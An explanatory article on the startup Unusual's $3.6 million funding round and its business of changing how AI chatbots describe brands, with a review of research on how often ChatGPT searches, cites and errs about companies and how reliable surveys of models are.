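# Unusual's $3.6 million funding round and the business of changing how AI describes brands

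## What did Unusual raise money to do, and who is behind it?

Unusual is a San Francisco startup that sells companies a way to change what AI chatbots write about them. It asks the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions about a customer, looks for the reasons behind the answers, and publishes web pages that it hopes will change future answers.

On 5 January 2026 Unusual announced that it had raised $3.6 million. SiliconANGLE's *Unusual raises $3.6M to shape how AI models talk about brands* (2026) lists five backers: the investment firms BoxGroup, Long Journey Ventures and Phosphor Capital; Max Mullen, who co-founded the grocery delivery company Instacart; and Y Combinator. Y Combinator is an accelerator that invests in batches of young companies and coaches them for a few months. According to Unusual's press release, which appears in MarTech Series' *Unusual Raises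 $3.6M Round*, the company will use the money for hiring and further work on its "AI optimization platform".

Unusual disclosed no valuation or revenue figure and named no lead investor (the one who normally negotiates the terms). Kulveer Taggar of Phosphor Capital said the company "is growing rapidly", but he had just invested in it. Y Combinator invests in every startup it accepts, and Unusual did not say whether the $3.6 million includes that earlier investment. SiliconANGLE called the round "early-stage funding", and Standout, a recruiting site, lists it as a seed round, the usual name for a startup's first substantial investment.

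The $3.6 million is a small sum for a software company. Y Combinator's *Jobs at Unusual* lists salaries from $125,000 to $220,000 a year. At the middle of that range, the money would pay ten people for about two years, with nothing left for other expenses.

### The founders and their earlier products

Will Jack, the chief executive, and Keller Maloney, the president, founded Unusual in 2024 and went through Y Combinator's Fall 2024 batch. The company's legal name is Pacific Intelligence Works, Inc. (Chowdhry, 2026, *Unusual*), and it trades as Unusual.

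Jack studied at MIT, worked at SpaceX, and previously founded Remedy Health, a healthcare startup backed by the venture firms Khosla and Greylock. According to the fullest biography, in Y Combinator's 2026 job advertisement *Chief of Staff*, Jack began research at MIT in 2014 on why language models produce the outputs they do, built an early prototype of SpaceX's Starlink system, and at sixteen turned the family microwave into a nuclear fusion reactor. Another Y Combinator advertisement, *Founding Engineer*, credits Jack as the first person to commercialize AI code generation, in 2019, while working on the HBO comedy *Silicon Valley*. These are the company's own accounts, written to attract recruits, and the last claim in particular would be hard to check.

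Maloney studied econometrics at Princeton, made 15,000 phone calls for the Biden presidential campaign in Pennsylvania, and was chief of staff and head of growth at a startup called Gatsby. The press release says Maloney worked for "Gatsby and 8VC", but later job advertisements describe 8VC, a venture firm, as an investor in Gatsby, which is probably correct. Both founders have some technical background, but Maloney has worked mostly in sales and growth, and the company has pitched itself to marketers from the start.

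Sources give two starting dates for Unusual, 2024 and 2025, because the founders changed products. Their first product, Aditto, launched on 13 November 2024, according to Startup Intros (2024). The founders said in Y Combinator's *Aditto* that it wrote new search ads every day, along with landing pages (the pages visitors reach by clicking an ad), so that a founder could run a campaign without hiring a marketer. They reported that their first customer doubled its leads in a week at half the cost per conversion. Their second product, already called Unusual, used AI to adapt a website to the ad, post or email that had brought each visitor there. A Y Combinator post preserved by Mike Gold promoted it as better than any amount of A/B testing (trying two versions of a page on different visitors).

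The current service is the company's third product. It went on sale in September 2025, when Jack and Maloney were still the only people at the company, according to AdExchanger's *This Startup Says Good Isn’t Good Enough*, an interview with the two founders. When the funding was announced, the company was more than a year old and the product about four months old. Both earlier products depended on people clicking through from search results and ads to a company's website, a habit that Jack and Maloney now expect chatbots to replace.

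### Why a company would pay for this

Companies have long paid for search engine optimization (SEO), which is work to make a page rank higher in a conventional search engine. The newer equivalent for AI, generative engine optimization (GEO), is work to make a source or brand appear more often or more prominently in AI-written answers. Some firms sell this as answer engine optimization (AEO).

Unusual offers GEO but presents it as the lesser half of the job. The other half it calls AI brand alignment, which means getting models to describe a brand as the brand describes itself. A company can appear in every relevant answer and still lose the sale if the answer calls it expensive, or suited only to small firms. In Jack's account a buyer used to search, read reviews, compare products and choose in separate steps, on separate websites, and now does all of it in one conversation with a chatbot.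 Rivals sell mainly visibility, Maloney argues, and treat the model as a search engine where Unusual treats it "more like human influencers". (One of those rivals, Profound, had raised $35 million in a single round the previous August, Fortune (2025) reported.)

Two cases show what can go wrong for a company. Reducto, an Unusual customer, makes software that extracts data from documents, and its clients include some of the ten largest American companies. When Unusual questioned AI models about Reducto, their answers described the product as good quality but niche, and meant for startups. That would have given a corporate buyer a reason to look elsewhere, and Reducto would never have heard about it. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency with no evident tie to Unusual, describes the other case in *AI Declined to Answer Prompts About Our Brand 31% of the Time*. The agency asked AI models what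 people say about working with it, and most answers mentioned high turnover among account managers. Seer traced the complaint to one negative client review from 2018, which had outweighed dozens of favourable ones.

The amount of business at stake is less certain. Maloney offered several figures in On Top of PR's *The PR playbook for getting recommended by AI with Unusual AI*, a podcast recorded on 26 November 2025: 700 million ChatGPT conversations about buying a product in 2024, a fall of 15 to 25 percent in the visits websites get from search, and almost 60 percent of Google searches ending without a click on any result. The interview was friendly, as the host, Jason Mudd, runs Axia Public Relations, a customer of Unusual. But when Mudd asked for the source of the 60 percent figure, Maloney could not name it on the spot. Mudd added that search traffic to Axia's clients had risen by double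 digits over the same period. Maloney replied that companies with a strong press presence gain from the change while others lose.

That may be true, but it means lost traffic is a problem for only some companies, so it doesn't give every company a reason to buy. The evidence that AI answers are spreading is stronger. SiliconANGLE cites a McKinsey survey in which half of Google searches already came with an AI summary, and McKinsey expected that share to reach 75 percent by 2028.

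### What the customer gets

A customer first picks the impression it wants to make, for example that its software suits large enterprises. Unusual then sends related questions to models from several developers, hundreds per brand according to the press release and thousands according to Maloney on the podcast. The questions resemble those in a customer survey, such as whether a product is better for startups or enterprises, whether it is a premium or budget option, and how good its customer support is from 1 to 10. Unusual condenses the answers into a perception score, which measures how strongly the models attribute a given quality to the brand. By Unusual's measurement, Reducto's score for "enterprise readiness" rose from 18 to 54 out of 100 in three months.

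Unusual then looks for causes. Many current models look up web pages before they answer and list the ones they used. Many also display a reasoning trace, a text in which the model appears to work through the question first. Unusual collects both and looks for patterns. On the podcast, Maloney gives the example of a law firm that specializes in patents but mentions on its website that it also handles corporate litigation. When a user asks a chatbot for a corporate litigator, the model finds the firm's claim, searches for supporting evidence, finds little, and recommends another firm. Jack calls this lack of available material a "knowledge gap".

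Unusual calls this kind of diagnosis black-box interpretability. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs. Researchers often examine the model's weights, the numbers set in training that hold the information it can use without looking anything up. A black-box method uses only the model's inputs and outputs. Unusual has little choice but to work this way, because the developers of ChatGPT and Claude do not publish the weights of their leading models.

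Unusual then tries to fill the gap with material that marketers divide into two kinds. Owned content is what a company publishes about itself on its website, blog or help pages. Earned media is what others publish about it without being paid. Maloney counts newspaper interviews, "best running shoes" lists, Wikipedia articles and Reddit threads as earned media, and considers it more important than owned content for getting a recommendation.

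Unusual also produces owned content itself, by writing and hosting pages for its customers. For Parley, an early customer in the legal AI market, it published pages on encryption, access controls and the handling of each law firm's data, after finding that the AI search service Perplexity had little material on these topics to draw on. Jack told AdExchanger that such pages are meant to be found by search engines rather than people, but that people must be able to open them and the customer's ordinary pages should rank above them. He rules out "cloaking", which means showing one page to a search engine's software and another to human visitors.

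Unusual can only advise on earned media. It identifies the publications and forums that models draw on in the customer's industry, and the customer has to get mentioned there itself. Jack discourages companies from going on Reddit to praise themselves.

Jack told AdExchanger that models favour informational prose, "almost like a scientific research paper", and that customers benefit from giving their competitors some credit. Maloney added that chatbots discount a company that calls itself "the best" or "the only" one of its kind. Unusual's own press release from the same month makes a similar claim, calling it "the first and only company" to do what it does.

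Finally, Unusual repeats its questions to see whether the answers have changed. It also records visits from the crawlers that AI companies use to collect web pages, which shows whether any of them have picked up the new material.

The only available price is second-hand. Extruct AI, a company database, reports that the section of Unusual's website written for AI systems lists plans from $3,499 a month, or about $42,000 a year. The entry may be out of date, because it still describes Unusual's main business as customizing websites by traffic source, the product the founders dropped, and names Adobe Target and Braze as the competitors. Outdated text that AI models can find online is an example of what Unusual's customers pay it to correct.

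### From "AI relations" to "market to AI agents"

Unusual has described itself in several ways in little more than a year. The launch text for its present service, still on the company's profile in Y Combinator's *Unusual*, calls the service "AI Relations", or public relations for AI models, and invites readers to try it free. An older copy of Y Combinator's *Unusual* has the slogan "Discover and change how AI models talk about your brand", names Reducto and the budgeting app Monarch Money as customers, and lists a team of two. The January press release added Axia and Popl to the named customers and mentioned "dozens more".

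Later in 2026 the slogan became "Market to AI agents". An agent here is an AI system that carries out tasks for its user instead of only answering questions. Y Combinator's *AI Strategist*, another job advertisement, gives the longest explanation of the change. According to the advertisement, people first trusted AI to search and summarize, then to advise, and will increasingly let it compare products and complete purchases. If that happens, a company will have to persuade the software, because no human will be reading its marketing material. The same advertisement calls Unusual "the AI interpretability platform for marketing and GTM teams" (GTM, for "go-to-market", covers sales and marketing).

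Unusual has already changed whom it sells to and how. The newer profile lists Change.org, the petition site, and the software company Astronomer as customers, and refers to brands in the Fortune 100, the hundred largest American companies by revenue. The job advertisements also mention "Big Five" marketing agencies. Unusual doesn't publicly name the Fortune 100 brands or the agencies, and applicants for the strategist job learn about current customers only after signing a confidentiality agreement. The strategist will lead projects for a group of clients and brief their chief executives. This is closer to consulting than to the free sign-up described in the launch text, and it requires more staff per customer.

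Unusual is short of staff. In Y Combinator's *Founding GTM Lead*, the company attributes its growth so far to "essentially one person running marketing and sales part-time", and reports that about 13 percent of the companies it wrote to in a recent sales campaign replied. Sarah Xu, who previously worked at Google and at the medical AI company Ambience Healthcare, has joined as head of go-to-market. In its advertisement for a chief of staff, Unusual says that demand exceeds its capacity and that it is "hiring like crazy". But a copy of its jobs page saved on 24 November 2026 still lists a team of four, with two positions open. Startups do not always keep that figure up to date, but if it is right, the company had added two people in the roughly ten months after it raised money to hire.

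Unusual had not raised a second round by early December 2026. Standout's listing gives the total raised as $3.6 million, and the future chief of staff's duties include preparing materials for "our next fundraising round".

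## Where does an AI's description of a company come from, and how often is it wrong?

A chatbot's description of a company can come from two places. One is the model's weights, which its developer fixed in training some time before the conversation. The other is retrieval, in which the service searches for web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. Unusual writes its pages mainly for retrieval. A new page can appear in search results soon after publication, but it can affect the weights only if a developer trains a later model on it, and outsiders can't tell whether or when that will happen.

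### From question to answer

*From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) includes a request for one accounting program in a set of 80 real prompts. When a buyer asks ChatGPT for such a suggestion, the model either answers from its weights or searches the web. The buyer can select search from a menu, but by default the system decides whether to search. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search when a question "would benefit from current information". Search Engine Land (2026), drawing on data from the marketing software company Semrush, adds that it searches when the user asks for sources or when the model has low confidence.

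If the AI doesn't search the web, a page published last week cannot affect its answer, and no one can trace the answer to particular pages. Graphite's *Do Not Force Search in Prompt Tracking* (2026) explains that the model has usually learned what it says from many examples.

If ChatGPT does search, it usually rewrites the question into one or more search queries. For the accounting request, Tannenbaum recorded one query for the best accounting software for small businesses and another for the features that matter when choosing. A supplier's page therefore has to match words the buyer never typed. ChatGPT may also use the buyer's approximate location, which it infers from the internet connection, or details it has saved from earlier conversations. It may send narrower queries after the first results come back.

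The search returns a ranked set of pages. OpenAI discloses little about the ranking except that it uses "multiple factors" and doesn't guarantee any site a place. To be eligible, a website must allow OpenAI's search crawler. The model then opens some of the results and uses their text, along with the buyer's question, to write an answer, which may cite some of the pages. The answer can also name a company without citing anything, or cite a page that doesn't support the sentence beside it. OpenAI advises users to open the sources and check.

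### The chance of a citation

A company's page can drop out at any of these steps. Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, expresses this as a product of three probabilities:

chance of citation = (chance that a search runs) × (chance that the search retrieves the page) × (chance that the model cites a page it has retrieved)

The second probability applies only when a search runs, and the third only when that search has found the page. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability, so it holds however ChatGPT works, as long as every citation comes from a search.

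In *Don't Measure Once* (2026), Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann estimate how often the first step, a web search, happens. In March 2026 they put 32 German-language questions about phone plans, running shoes, laptops and house sales to four AI services from a server in Switzerland, up to ten times each. ChatGPT's answers had no citations in 57.8 percent of runs, which they took to mean that no search had run. That leaves a 42.2 percent chance of a search. If the search then finds a given page 30 percent of the time, and the model cites the page in half of those cases, the chance that an answer cites the page is 0.422 × 0.30 × 0.50, or about 6 percent. The 30 and 50 percent are assumptions, because outsiders seldom see all the pages a search returned.

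Excluding answers without citations would raise the result to 15 percent. A company that bought that figure would think its page was more than twice as visible as it really was.

The first probability varies greatly with the question. Schulte and colleagues included several questions that few people would need the web to answer, such as how a notebook differs from a laptop. In August 2026, Graphite, which sells AI search marketing, collected answers to 100 questions comparing products or companies and found signs of a search in 58 percent. *ChatGPT Grounding Study* (2026), by cloro, which sells automated collection of AI answers, found that ChatGPT searched the web when answering 86.5 percent of commercial questions and 0.9 percent of informational ones. With the same assumed 30 and 50 percent, the chance of a citation changes as follows.

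| Questions put to ChatGPT | Source | Chance of a search | Chance of a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss consumer questions, March 2026 | Schulte and colleagues | 42.2% | 6.3% |
| Comparisons, August 2026 | Graphite | 58% | 8.7% |
| Commercial questions, August 2026 | cloro | 86.5% | 13.0% |
| Informational questions, August 2026 | cloro | 0.9% | 0.1% |

The two August figures for buyers' questions differ partly because the firms counted searches differently. cloro accepted a citation as proof of a search, while Graphite required a visible search query or list of results because ChatGPT had begun inserting some links with no sign of a search in May 2026. Martinez's formula now needs an extra term for such citations. In addition, 231 of cloro's 865 attempts produced no answer.

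Only 7 percent of ChatGPT's answers to Americans carry citations, according to the web analytics company Similarweb, as quoted by Graphite. Most of those conversations have nothing to do with buying anything, so the low figure is not necessarily bad news for a firm like Unusual. When someone is choosing a product, ChatGPT often searches the web, and perhaps usually does.

OpenAI can change how often ChatGPT searches the web at any time. According to MediaPost (2026), Semrush found that the share of ChatGPT sessions with search enabled ranged from 15 to 66.3 percent between October 2024 and February 2026, and fell every month from November onward. When the share falls, a company can lose citations even if neither it nor its competitors have changed their pages.

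### Companies that appear without a citation

For most of Unusual's customers, a link matters less than whether the answer names them and what it says about them. Tannenbaum, who works for Aiso, a seller of AI visibility tools, examined 34,960 GPT and Gemini answers from 75 Aiso projects. The questions did not mention the company being tracked. When the models neither cited the company's website nor searched for the company by name, 2.8 percent of GPT answers and 3.8 percent of Gemini answers mentioned it. When they cited the website without searching for the name, the figures were 49.0 and 58.4 percent.

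Some of this gap is expected, because a question that suits a company well makes both a citation and a mention more likely. Tannenbaum therefore also compared repeated runs of the same question. Runs that cited the company's site still mentioned the company more often, by about 40 percentage points on GPT and 49 on Gemini. This does not prove that the citation caused the mention, because other things could have changed between runs, such as which third-party pages the search found.

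Well-known companies depend on citations much less. In a separate test, Tannenbaum asked ChatGPT 16 questions ten times each on behalf of a company referred to as Organization B. ChatGPT mentioned the company's strongest competitor 74 times but cited the competitor's own pages 7 times. Forty of the 160 answers had no citations, and of those 40, the competitor appeared in 30 and Organization B in none.

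The model had most likely learned about the competitor in training, though Tannenbaum notes that an unseen search could produce the same pattern. Graphite's experiment also suggests that models tend to name different companies when they search the web than when they rely on their training. For questions that never led to a search on their own, forcing a search changed the share of answers naming a given brand by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with about four expected by chance.

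### Recognizing a name and recommending it

A model may have information about a company and still leave it out when a buyer asks for suggestions. *The Discovery Gap* (Sharma, 2026) tested this with 112 products from the 2025 leaderboard of Product Hunt, a website where startups launch products and visitors vote for them. For each product, Sharma asked three questions that named it, such as "What is [ProductName]?", and seven that named only its category, such as a request for the best new tools of that type. Sharma put one set of questions to an OpenAI model and another to Perplexity, for 2,240 in all.

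The OpenAI model, which Sharma calls ChatGPT, named the product in 99.4 percent of answers to the first group of questions and 3.32 percent of answers to the second. Perplexity's figures were 94.3 and 8.29 percent.

The high figures almost certainly overstate what the models knew. Sharma counted any answer that contained the product's name as a success, but the question had already supplied the name. Even an answer like "I have never heard of [product]" would have counted. The "ChatGPT" in the study was gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, running without web search. Sharma points out that such a model cannot know about products launched after its training data ends. That is hard to reconcile with near-perfect recognition of products from a 2025 leaderboard.

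An answer that recommends five or ten productivity tools must omit hundreds of others, so a low rate for any one of them is normal. Counting the products that appeared at least once in answer to a category question is more informative. Of the 112 products, 6 did so on gpt-4o-mini and 31 on Perplexity, which searches the web. Retrieval is therefore the more promising way for a new company to get into an answer, although the two systems differ in other ways too.

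Sharma also scored each product's website for features that GEO guides recommend, including statistics, citations and technical vocabulary. The scores had no significant relationship with how often either system suggested the product. On Perplexity, products with links from more websites were suggested more often, and this relationship was significant (a correlation of 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation). The scoring relied on simple text patterns and would have missed a lot of what makes a page useful. Still, the result weakens the case for services that sell improvements to a company's own pages.

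Older companies have the same difficulty. Seer Interactive, the marketing agency that found AI models repeating an old complaint about staff turnover, also tested the models' answers about the rest of its business. They answered direct questions about Seer correctly 90.4 percent of the time. For questions comparing it with other agencies, 18.8 percent of the answers were correct, and Seer classed 80.3 percent as "no answer". When Seer asked about digital marketing agencies with headquarters in Philadelphia, its home city, it got a long list that did not include Seer.

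### The same question in another language

The language of the question can also affect whether a supplier appears. For *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, Żatuchin (2026) asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers on 29 and 30 August 2026, using internet connections in Berlin, Oslo, Istanbul and Tallinn. Żatuchin ran the question six times for each combination of language and city.

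ChatGPT named the local suppliers Fiken, Tripletex and Conta every time it was asked in Norwegian from Oslo, and never named a global product. When asked in English over the same connection, it named FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave every time and Fiken once. It named no Estonian supplier when asked in English from Tallinn. In two of those six answers, it noted that the user was in Estonia and that tax and invoicing rules there favoured a local system, but then listed five foreign products. Results in Russian, which a large minority in Estonia speaks, fell in between, with the Estonian product Merit Aktiva appearing in four of six runs and global products in all six.

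Location had a separate effect. A question in Turkish from Berlin brought an answer in Turkish that mostly recommended German software.

Żatuchin then repeated the test with project management software, and the language made no difference. ClickUp and Asana dominated in every language, and no domestic supplier appeared, although Germany has several. Żatuchin suggests that language matters where national law shapes the product, as it does in accounting. That is plausible, but it rests on two categories and six runs per combination, and Żatuchin works for Rankfor.AI, a firm in the AI visibility business. The cause of the language effect is also uncertain. The model's weights may associate Norwegian with Norwegian companies, or a search in Norwegian may find Norwegian pages. ChatGPT's website gave its answers without citations, so Żatuchin could not tell which.

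In an earlier study, *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) had four models complete sentences about shoes, clothes, drinks and electronics. All four tended to pair global brands with favourable words and local brands with unfavourable ones, even when the sentences said only "global brand" or "local brand".

But when the prompt stated the buyer's country and set equal prices, three of the four models usually recommended the local option. GPT-4o did so in 75 percent of cases, Llama 3 in 85 percent and Mistral in 76 percent, but Gemma did so in only 23 percent. For electronics, however, GPT-4o chose the global brand 98 percent of the time. Developers have since replaced these models, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested them only in English. Taken with Żatuchin's results, though, their work suggests that an Estonian freelancer who prefers to write in English should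 mention Estonia in the question. A company that checks its reputation only in English may also get a misleading picture of what its customers abroad read.

### How often are the answers wrong?

In the funding announcement published in MarTech Series, Jack said that ChatGPT "constantly misrepresents products and services". Seer's study is the most direct test of this claim. From 1 May to 9 June 2026, Seer asked six AI services 1,562 questions about itself and collected 28,123 answers. The questions covered 87 facts and claims about the agency, including its founding year, executives, services and typical clients.

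On average, 2.8 percent of responses were wrong and 31.2 percent contained no answer. When a service answered, it was right 95.9 percent of the time. ChatGPT did better than average, with 1.3 percent of its responses wrong and 98.2 percent right when it answered. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had the highest error rate at 5.7 percent. Claude had the lowest, at 1.1 percent, but gave no answer 46.3 percent of the time and often referred the user to Seer's website.

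The errors were also concentrated in a few subjects. Seer counted 223 answers that mentioned its former office in San Diego, 109 that listed services it does not offer, and 85 that got its headcount wrong. These would make up roughly half of all the wrong answers. Seer expects to take days or weeks to correct errors that come from outdated directories or a misreading of its site. It expects to take months to correct errors that come from a model's weights, because those corrections have to wait for a new model.

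Seer is only one company, and it is unusually well documented. It has invested heavily in its own AI visibility, and its website supplied 35 percent of all the citations. A small manufacturer with little on its website might do much worse. Seer graded the answers itself and sells help with the problems it was measuring, so it had a reason to find many errors. That makes the low error rate more credible. The 31.2 percent figure is more doubtful, because much of it comes from comparative questions, where Seer seems to have counted a list of agencies that left it out as a failure to answer. For direct questions, errors and non-answers together came to less than 10 percent.

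False statements about companies do occur, and some are expensive. In 2025, Adrian Holovaty, who runs the sheet music service Soundslice, noticed that users were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed as plain text. ChatGPT had been crediting Soundslice with a feature it did not have. The company responded by building the feature, as Holovaty (2025) describes in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*. In MediaPost's *AI Found Crediting Brand Trademarks To Rivals*, the marketing agency Aimclear reported that models had attributed some brands' trademarks to competitors.

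Cases like these don't show how common such errors are. Martinez cites a broader audit of Google's AI Overviews by Xu and colleagues, who judged about 11 percent of 98,020 claims to have insufficient support. Some of those claims may still be true, so the share of false claims could be lower. Neither this figure nor Seer's supports saying that such errors happen "constantly".

Jack's complaint is stronger if it refers to the models' judgments. According to SiliconANGLE, models described Reducto as "growth-stage", which may well be accurate for a young startup, and concluded that it was not ready for large enterprises. That conclusion is an opinion, and Reducto's very large customers are good evidence against it. The remark about turnover at Seer is similar, because the models presented one client's actual complaint as what people generally say.

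Seer considers judgments of this sort the hardest to change, because there may be no single page to correct. They are also hard to score, because there is no agreed correct answer to compare them with. Some are merely unflattering. For example, Seer watches for models that call it a "general digital agency" when it would prefer "analytics-first consultancy", though a reader might reasonably think either description fair.

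AI brand alignment uses the brand's own description of itself as the standard, so it doesn't distinguish unfair judgments from merely unflattering ones. Unusual has not published a comparison of Reducto's product with what large companies need, which would be necessary to tell whether Reducto's starting score for enterprise readiness was too low.

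## Can you survey an AI model about a brand and trust the answers?

Unusual gets its perception scores by surveying AI models. An older copy of its Y Combinator profile lists some of the impressions customers have worked towards, such as "customer-obsessed" instead of "scrappy", and "a solid bet for the middle market" instead of "good for startups".

The funding announcement in MarTech Series quotes one of the survey questions: "in your mind, is [brand] a better solution for startups or enterprises?" According to AdExchanger, Unusual updates its tools as new versions of the models come out. That keeps the survey current, but a score can then change simply because the models have changed.

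Unusual's public descriptions don't explain how it turns the answers into a score out of 100. A score of 18 for enterprise readiness could mean that 18 percent of answers chose "enterprises" over "startups", or that models rated the product 1.8 out of 10 on average. The first result could occur even if models rate the product as only slightly better for startups, while the second would mean they rate it as very poor for large companies.

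To explain a score, Unusual looks for patterns in the reasoning traces and cited pages. For example, if the answers that call a product "niche" keep citing the same old launch article, that article may be the cause. Unusual promises on its Y Combinator profile to show "the *why* behind each opinion", but AdExchanger more cautiously describes the company as "surmising" the reasoning behind the answers.

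### What a black-box method can find

Unusual calls this procedure black-box interpretability. The name is close to a contradiction because interpretability usually means looking inside the model, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* explains.

A researcher who has a model's weights can test whether an idea such as "enterprise software" affected its answer. The researcher records the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer, and looks for a pattern associated with the idea. The researcher then suppresses that pattern and runs the model again to see whether the answer changes. Warwick Business School contrasts this approach, called mechanistic interpretability, with questioning AI the way people question one another.

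Someone without access to a model's weights can run experiments by changing its input. They could give the model the same web pages with and without a supplier's list of large customers, and compare the answers over many runs. If the answers differ consistently, the list caused the difference. A survey followed by a search for patterns gives weaker evidence, because a page and an opinion can appear together even if the page didn't cause the opinion. Unusual's public descriptions mention the survey and the search for patterns, but no controlled experiment of this kind.

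### Share of Model and the car-brand experiment

Other marketers question models about brands. The agency Jellyfish sells a measure called Share of Model. INSEAD Knowledge's *Meet the Model* describes the measure. INSEAD is a business school, but two Jellyfish employees co-wrote the article.

Share of Model has three parts. The mention rate is how often a brand appears in answers about its category. The human-AI awareness gap compares a brand's standing among AI models with its standing in consumer surveys. Brand sentiment covers the strengths and weaknesses that models attribute to the brand.

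In a test on Italian laundry detergents, Ariel received nearly 24 percent of mentions on Meta's Llama and less than 1 percent on Google's Gemini. Chanteclair received 19 percent on Perplexity and none on Llama. In a similar analysis of cars, Tesla and BMW were prominent among both people and models. Rivian, an electric vehicle startup, was more prominent in models than among people, while the reverse was true of Lincoln and Jaguar.

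The awareness gap has an advantage over Unusual's perception score because consumer surveys provide a benchmark outside the model. Sentiment has no such benchmark. The article gives no margins of error, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as Ariel's.

A second INSEAD article, *Can Brands Desired by Humans Appeal to AI Too?* in INSEAD Knowledge, reports an experiment. The researchers showed ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini six car brands against either a plain background or a luxurious one with a Van Gogh painting in a gilded frame, and asked each model what it would pay. They collected 5,400 evaluations, or 150 for each combination of brand, AI model and background.

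The luxurious background raised the value of a Mercedes and lowered that of a Porsche on all three models. The value of a Ferrari fell on ChatGPT, rose on Claude and stayed the same on Gemini.

A model has no money, so its "willingness to pay" is not a price forecast. But the researchers changed only the background, so they could attribute the differences to it. The Ferrari result also shows why averaging several models into one score can mislead. A rise on Claude and a fall on ChatGPT could cancel out, and the average would suggest that the background had no effect.

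### Asking the same question again

Researchers often compare the lists in two answers with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items in both lists divided by the number of distinct items across the two. Suppose one answer recommends running shoes from Nike, Brooks, Asics and Hoka, and another recommends Nike, Brooks, Adidas and On. Two of the six brands appear in both answers, so the index is 2 ÷ 6, or 0.33. Identical lists score 1, and lists with nothing in common score 0.

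Schulte and colleagues, whose Swiss consumer questions gave the estimate of how often ChatGPT searches the web, applied this index to answers from four AI services. They asked the same questions every day for about six weeks, and also repeated them up to ten times in quick succession. The table gives the range of averages across product categories.

| What the answers contained | Overlap from one day to the next | Overlap within 24 hours |
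|---|---|---|
| Cited sources | 0.34–0.42 | 0.32–0.43 |
| Brands named | 0.45–0.59 | 0.33–0.48 |

Answers given a day apart were at least as similar to each other as answers given on the same day, so most of the variation came from chance within the services and little came from new web pages or software updates.

Schulte and colleagues overstate the turnover when they take an index of 0.35 to mean that about 65 percent of sources change overnight. In the running-shoe example, half of each list stays the same even though the index is 0.33.

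Schulte and colleagues recommend running each question at least seven times a day to track brands and eight to track sources, and pooling the results over two to four weeks. Pooling matters because seven runs leave a wide margin of error. For a brand that appears in half of all answers, the usual formula gives 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 7), or about 37 percentage points either way. Their own estimate is about 16 points, but they got it by resampling only ten runs per question. Two weeks at seven runs a day makes 98 runs, which reduces the formula's margin to about 10 points. Martinez advises against treating seven or eight as a general rule and suggests repeating a question until the margin is small enough for the decision at hand.

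Establishing the order of a list takes even more runs. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) put each of 200 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026, 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States. Two answers to the same question named different items first 32 percent of the time. When one item came first far more often than any other, eight runs were almost always enough to identify it. When the top two items came first at rates within 10 percentage points of each other, eight runs were enough only about half the time, and 25 runs about 60 percent of the time.

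Rand Fishkin of the market research firm SparkToro and Patrick O'Donnell of the AI tracking startup Gumshoe got more extreme results for complete lists. They collected 2,961 answers and found less than a 1 in 100 chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI would return the same list of brands twice, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*. Search Engine Land's summary of the study calls ranking positions "effectively meaningless". That goes too far, since Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found a clear leader in seven out of ten cases, although many of their questions weren't about products. The SparkToro study also found that the share of answers naming a brand was much steadier than the brand's position in the list.

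For its study *Does the Company AI Recommends First Stay the Same?*, the marketing agency BusySeed put 160 commercial questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini every week from late April to early August 2026. The company named first changed in 56.4 percent of week-to-week comparisons. BusySeed did not repeat questions within a week, so it can't tell how much of this was chance rather than real change.

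### Are opinions steadier than lists?

Unusual mainly asks for judgments, and research on those is scarcer. The closest study is *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, by Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025). They asked five AI search systems the same questions twice, five minutes apart. Each question allowed only a yes, no or mixed answer. Where possible, they set the temperature to zero to minimize randomness in the output. Between 9 and 27 percent of the answers still changed category. For instance, Google's AI Overviews correctly said that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre, then said five minutes later that it does.

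Busch-Geertsema and colleagues add that answers to subjective questions were less stable than answers to objective ones. Whether a product suits large enterprises is a fairly subjective question.

Some evidence points the other way. Detailed, a search marketing site owned by the software company Ahrefs, tracked the tone of AI comments on several recommended brands and gave most of them consistency scores between 86 and 90 percent. But it checked one example per brand and used AI to score the tone. It also notes that models are nearly always positive about what they recommend, which makes consistency likely.

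Averaging removes much of this noise. If 500 separate questions each had a 50 percent chance of a favourable answer, the margin of error on the overall percentage would be about 4 points. Asking 50 questions ten times each would be less informative, because repeated answers to one question tend to agree. If they always agreed, the margin would be about 14 points. Asking the same questions before and after a campaign also reduces the noise, because differences between questions largely cancel out. With hundreds of questions, chance alone would rarely produce a rise like the 36 points Unusual reported for Reducto.

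Reliable averages can still be averages of the wrong thing, however, and this is where the wording of the questions matters.

### How the wording shapes the answer

The question about startups or enterprises offers two answers, so it pushes a model to choose one even if the model would otherwise have described the product as suitable for both or had too little information to judge.

Researchers who study the political opinions of models have dealt with this problem for years. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) explains that they turned to multiple-choice surveys because free text is hard to score and polling organizations already have answers from the public for comparison. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), researchers asked models to respond to statements from a popular political questionnaire, first by choosing from its fixed options and then in their own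 words. The models often switched sides on an issue between the two formats. Small changes in phrasing also affected the free-text answers, so open questions don't fully solve the problem.

Developers have since replaced the models in that study, but the effect remains. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in models, reviews the evidence and concludes that making models choose from fixed options systematically changes their answers, though studies disagree about how. In one, the answers were close to random after researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, models showed stronger cultural leanings without fixed options. A third found fairly consistent answers in both formats.

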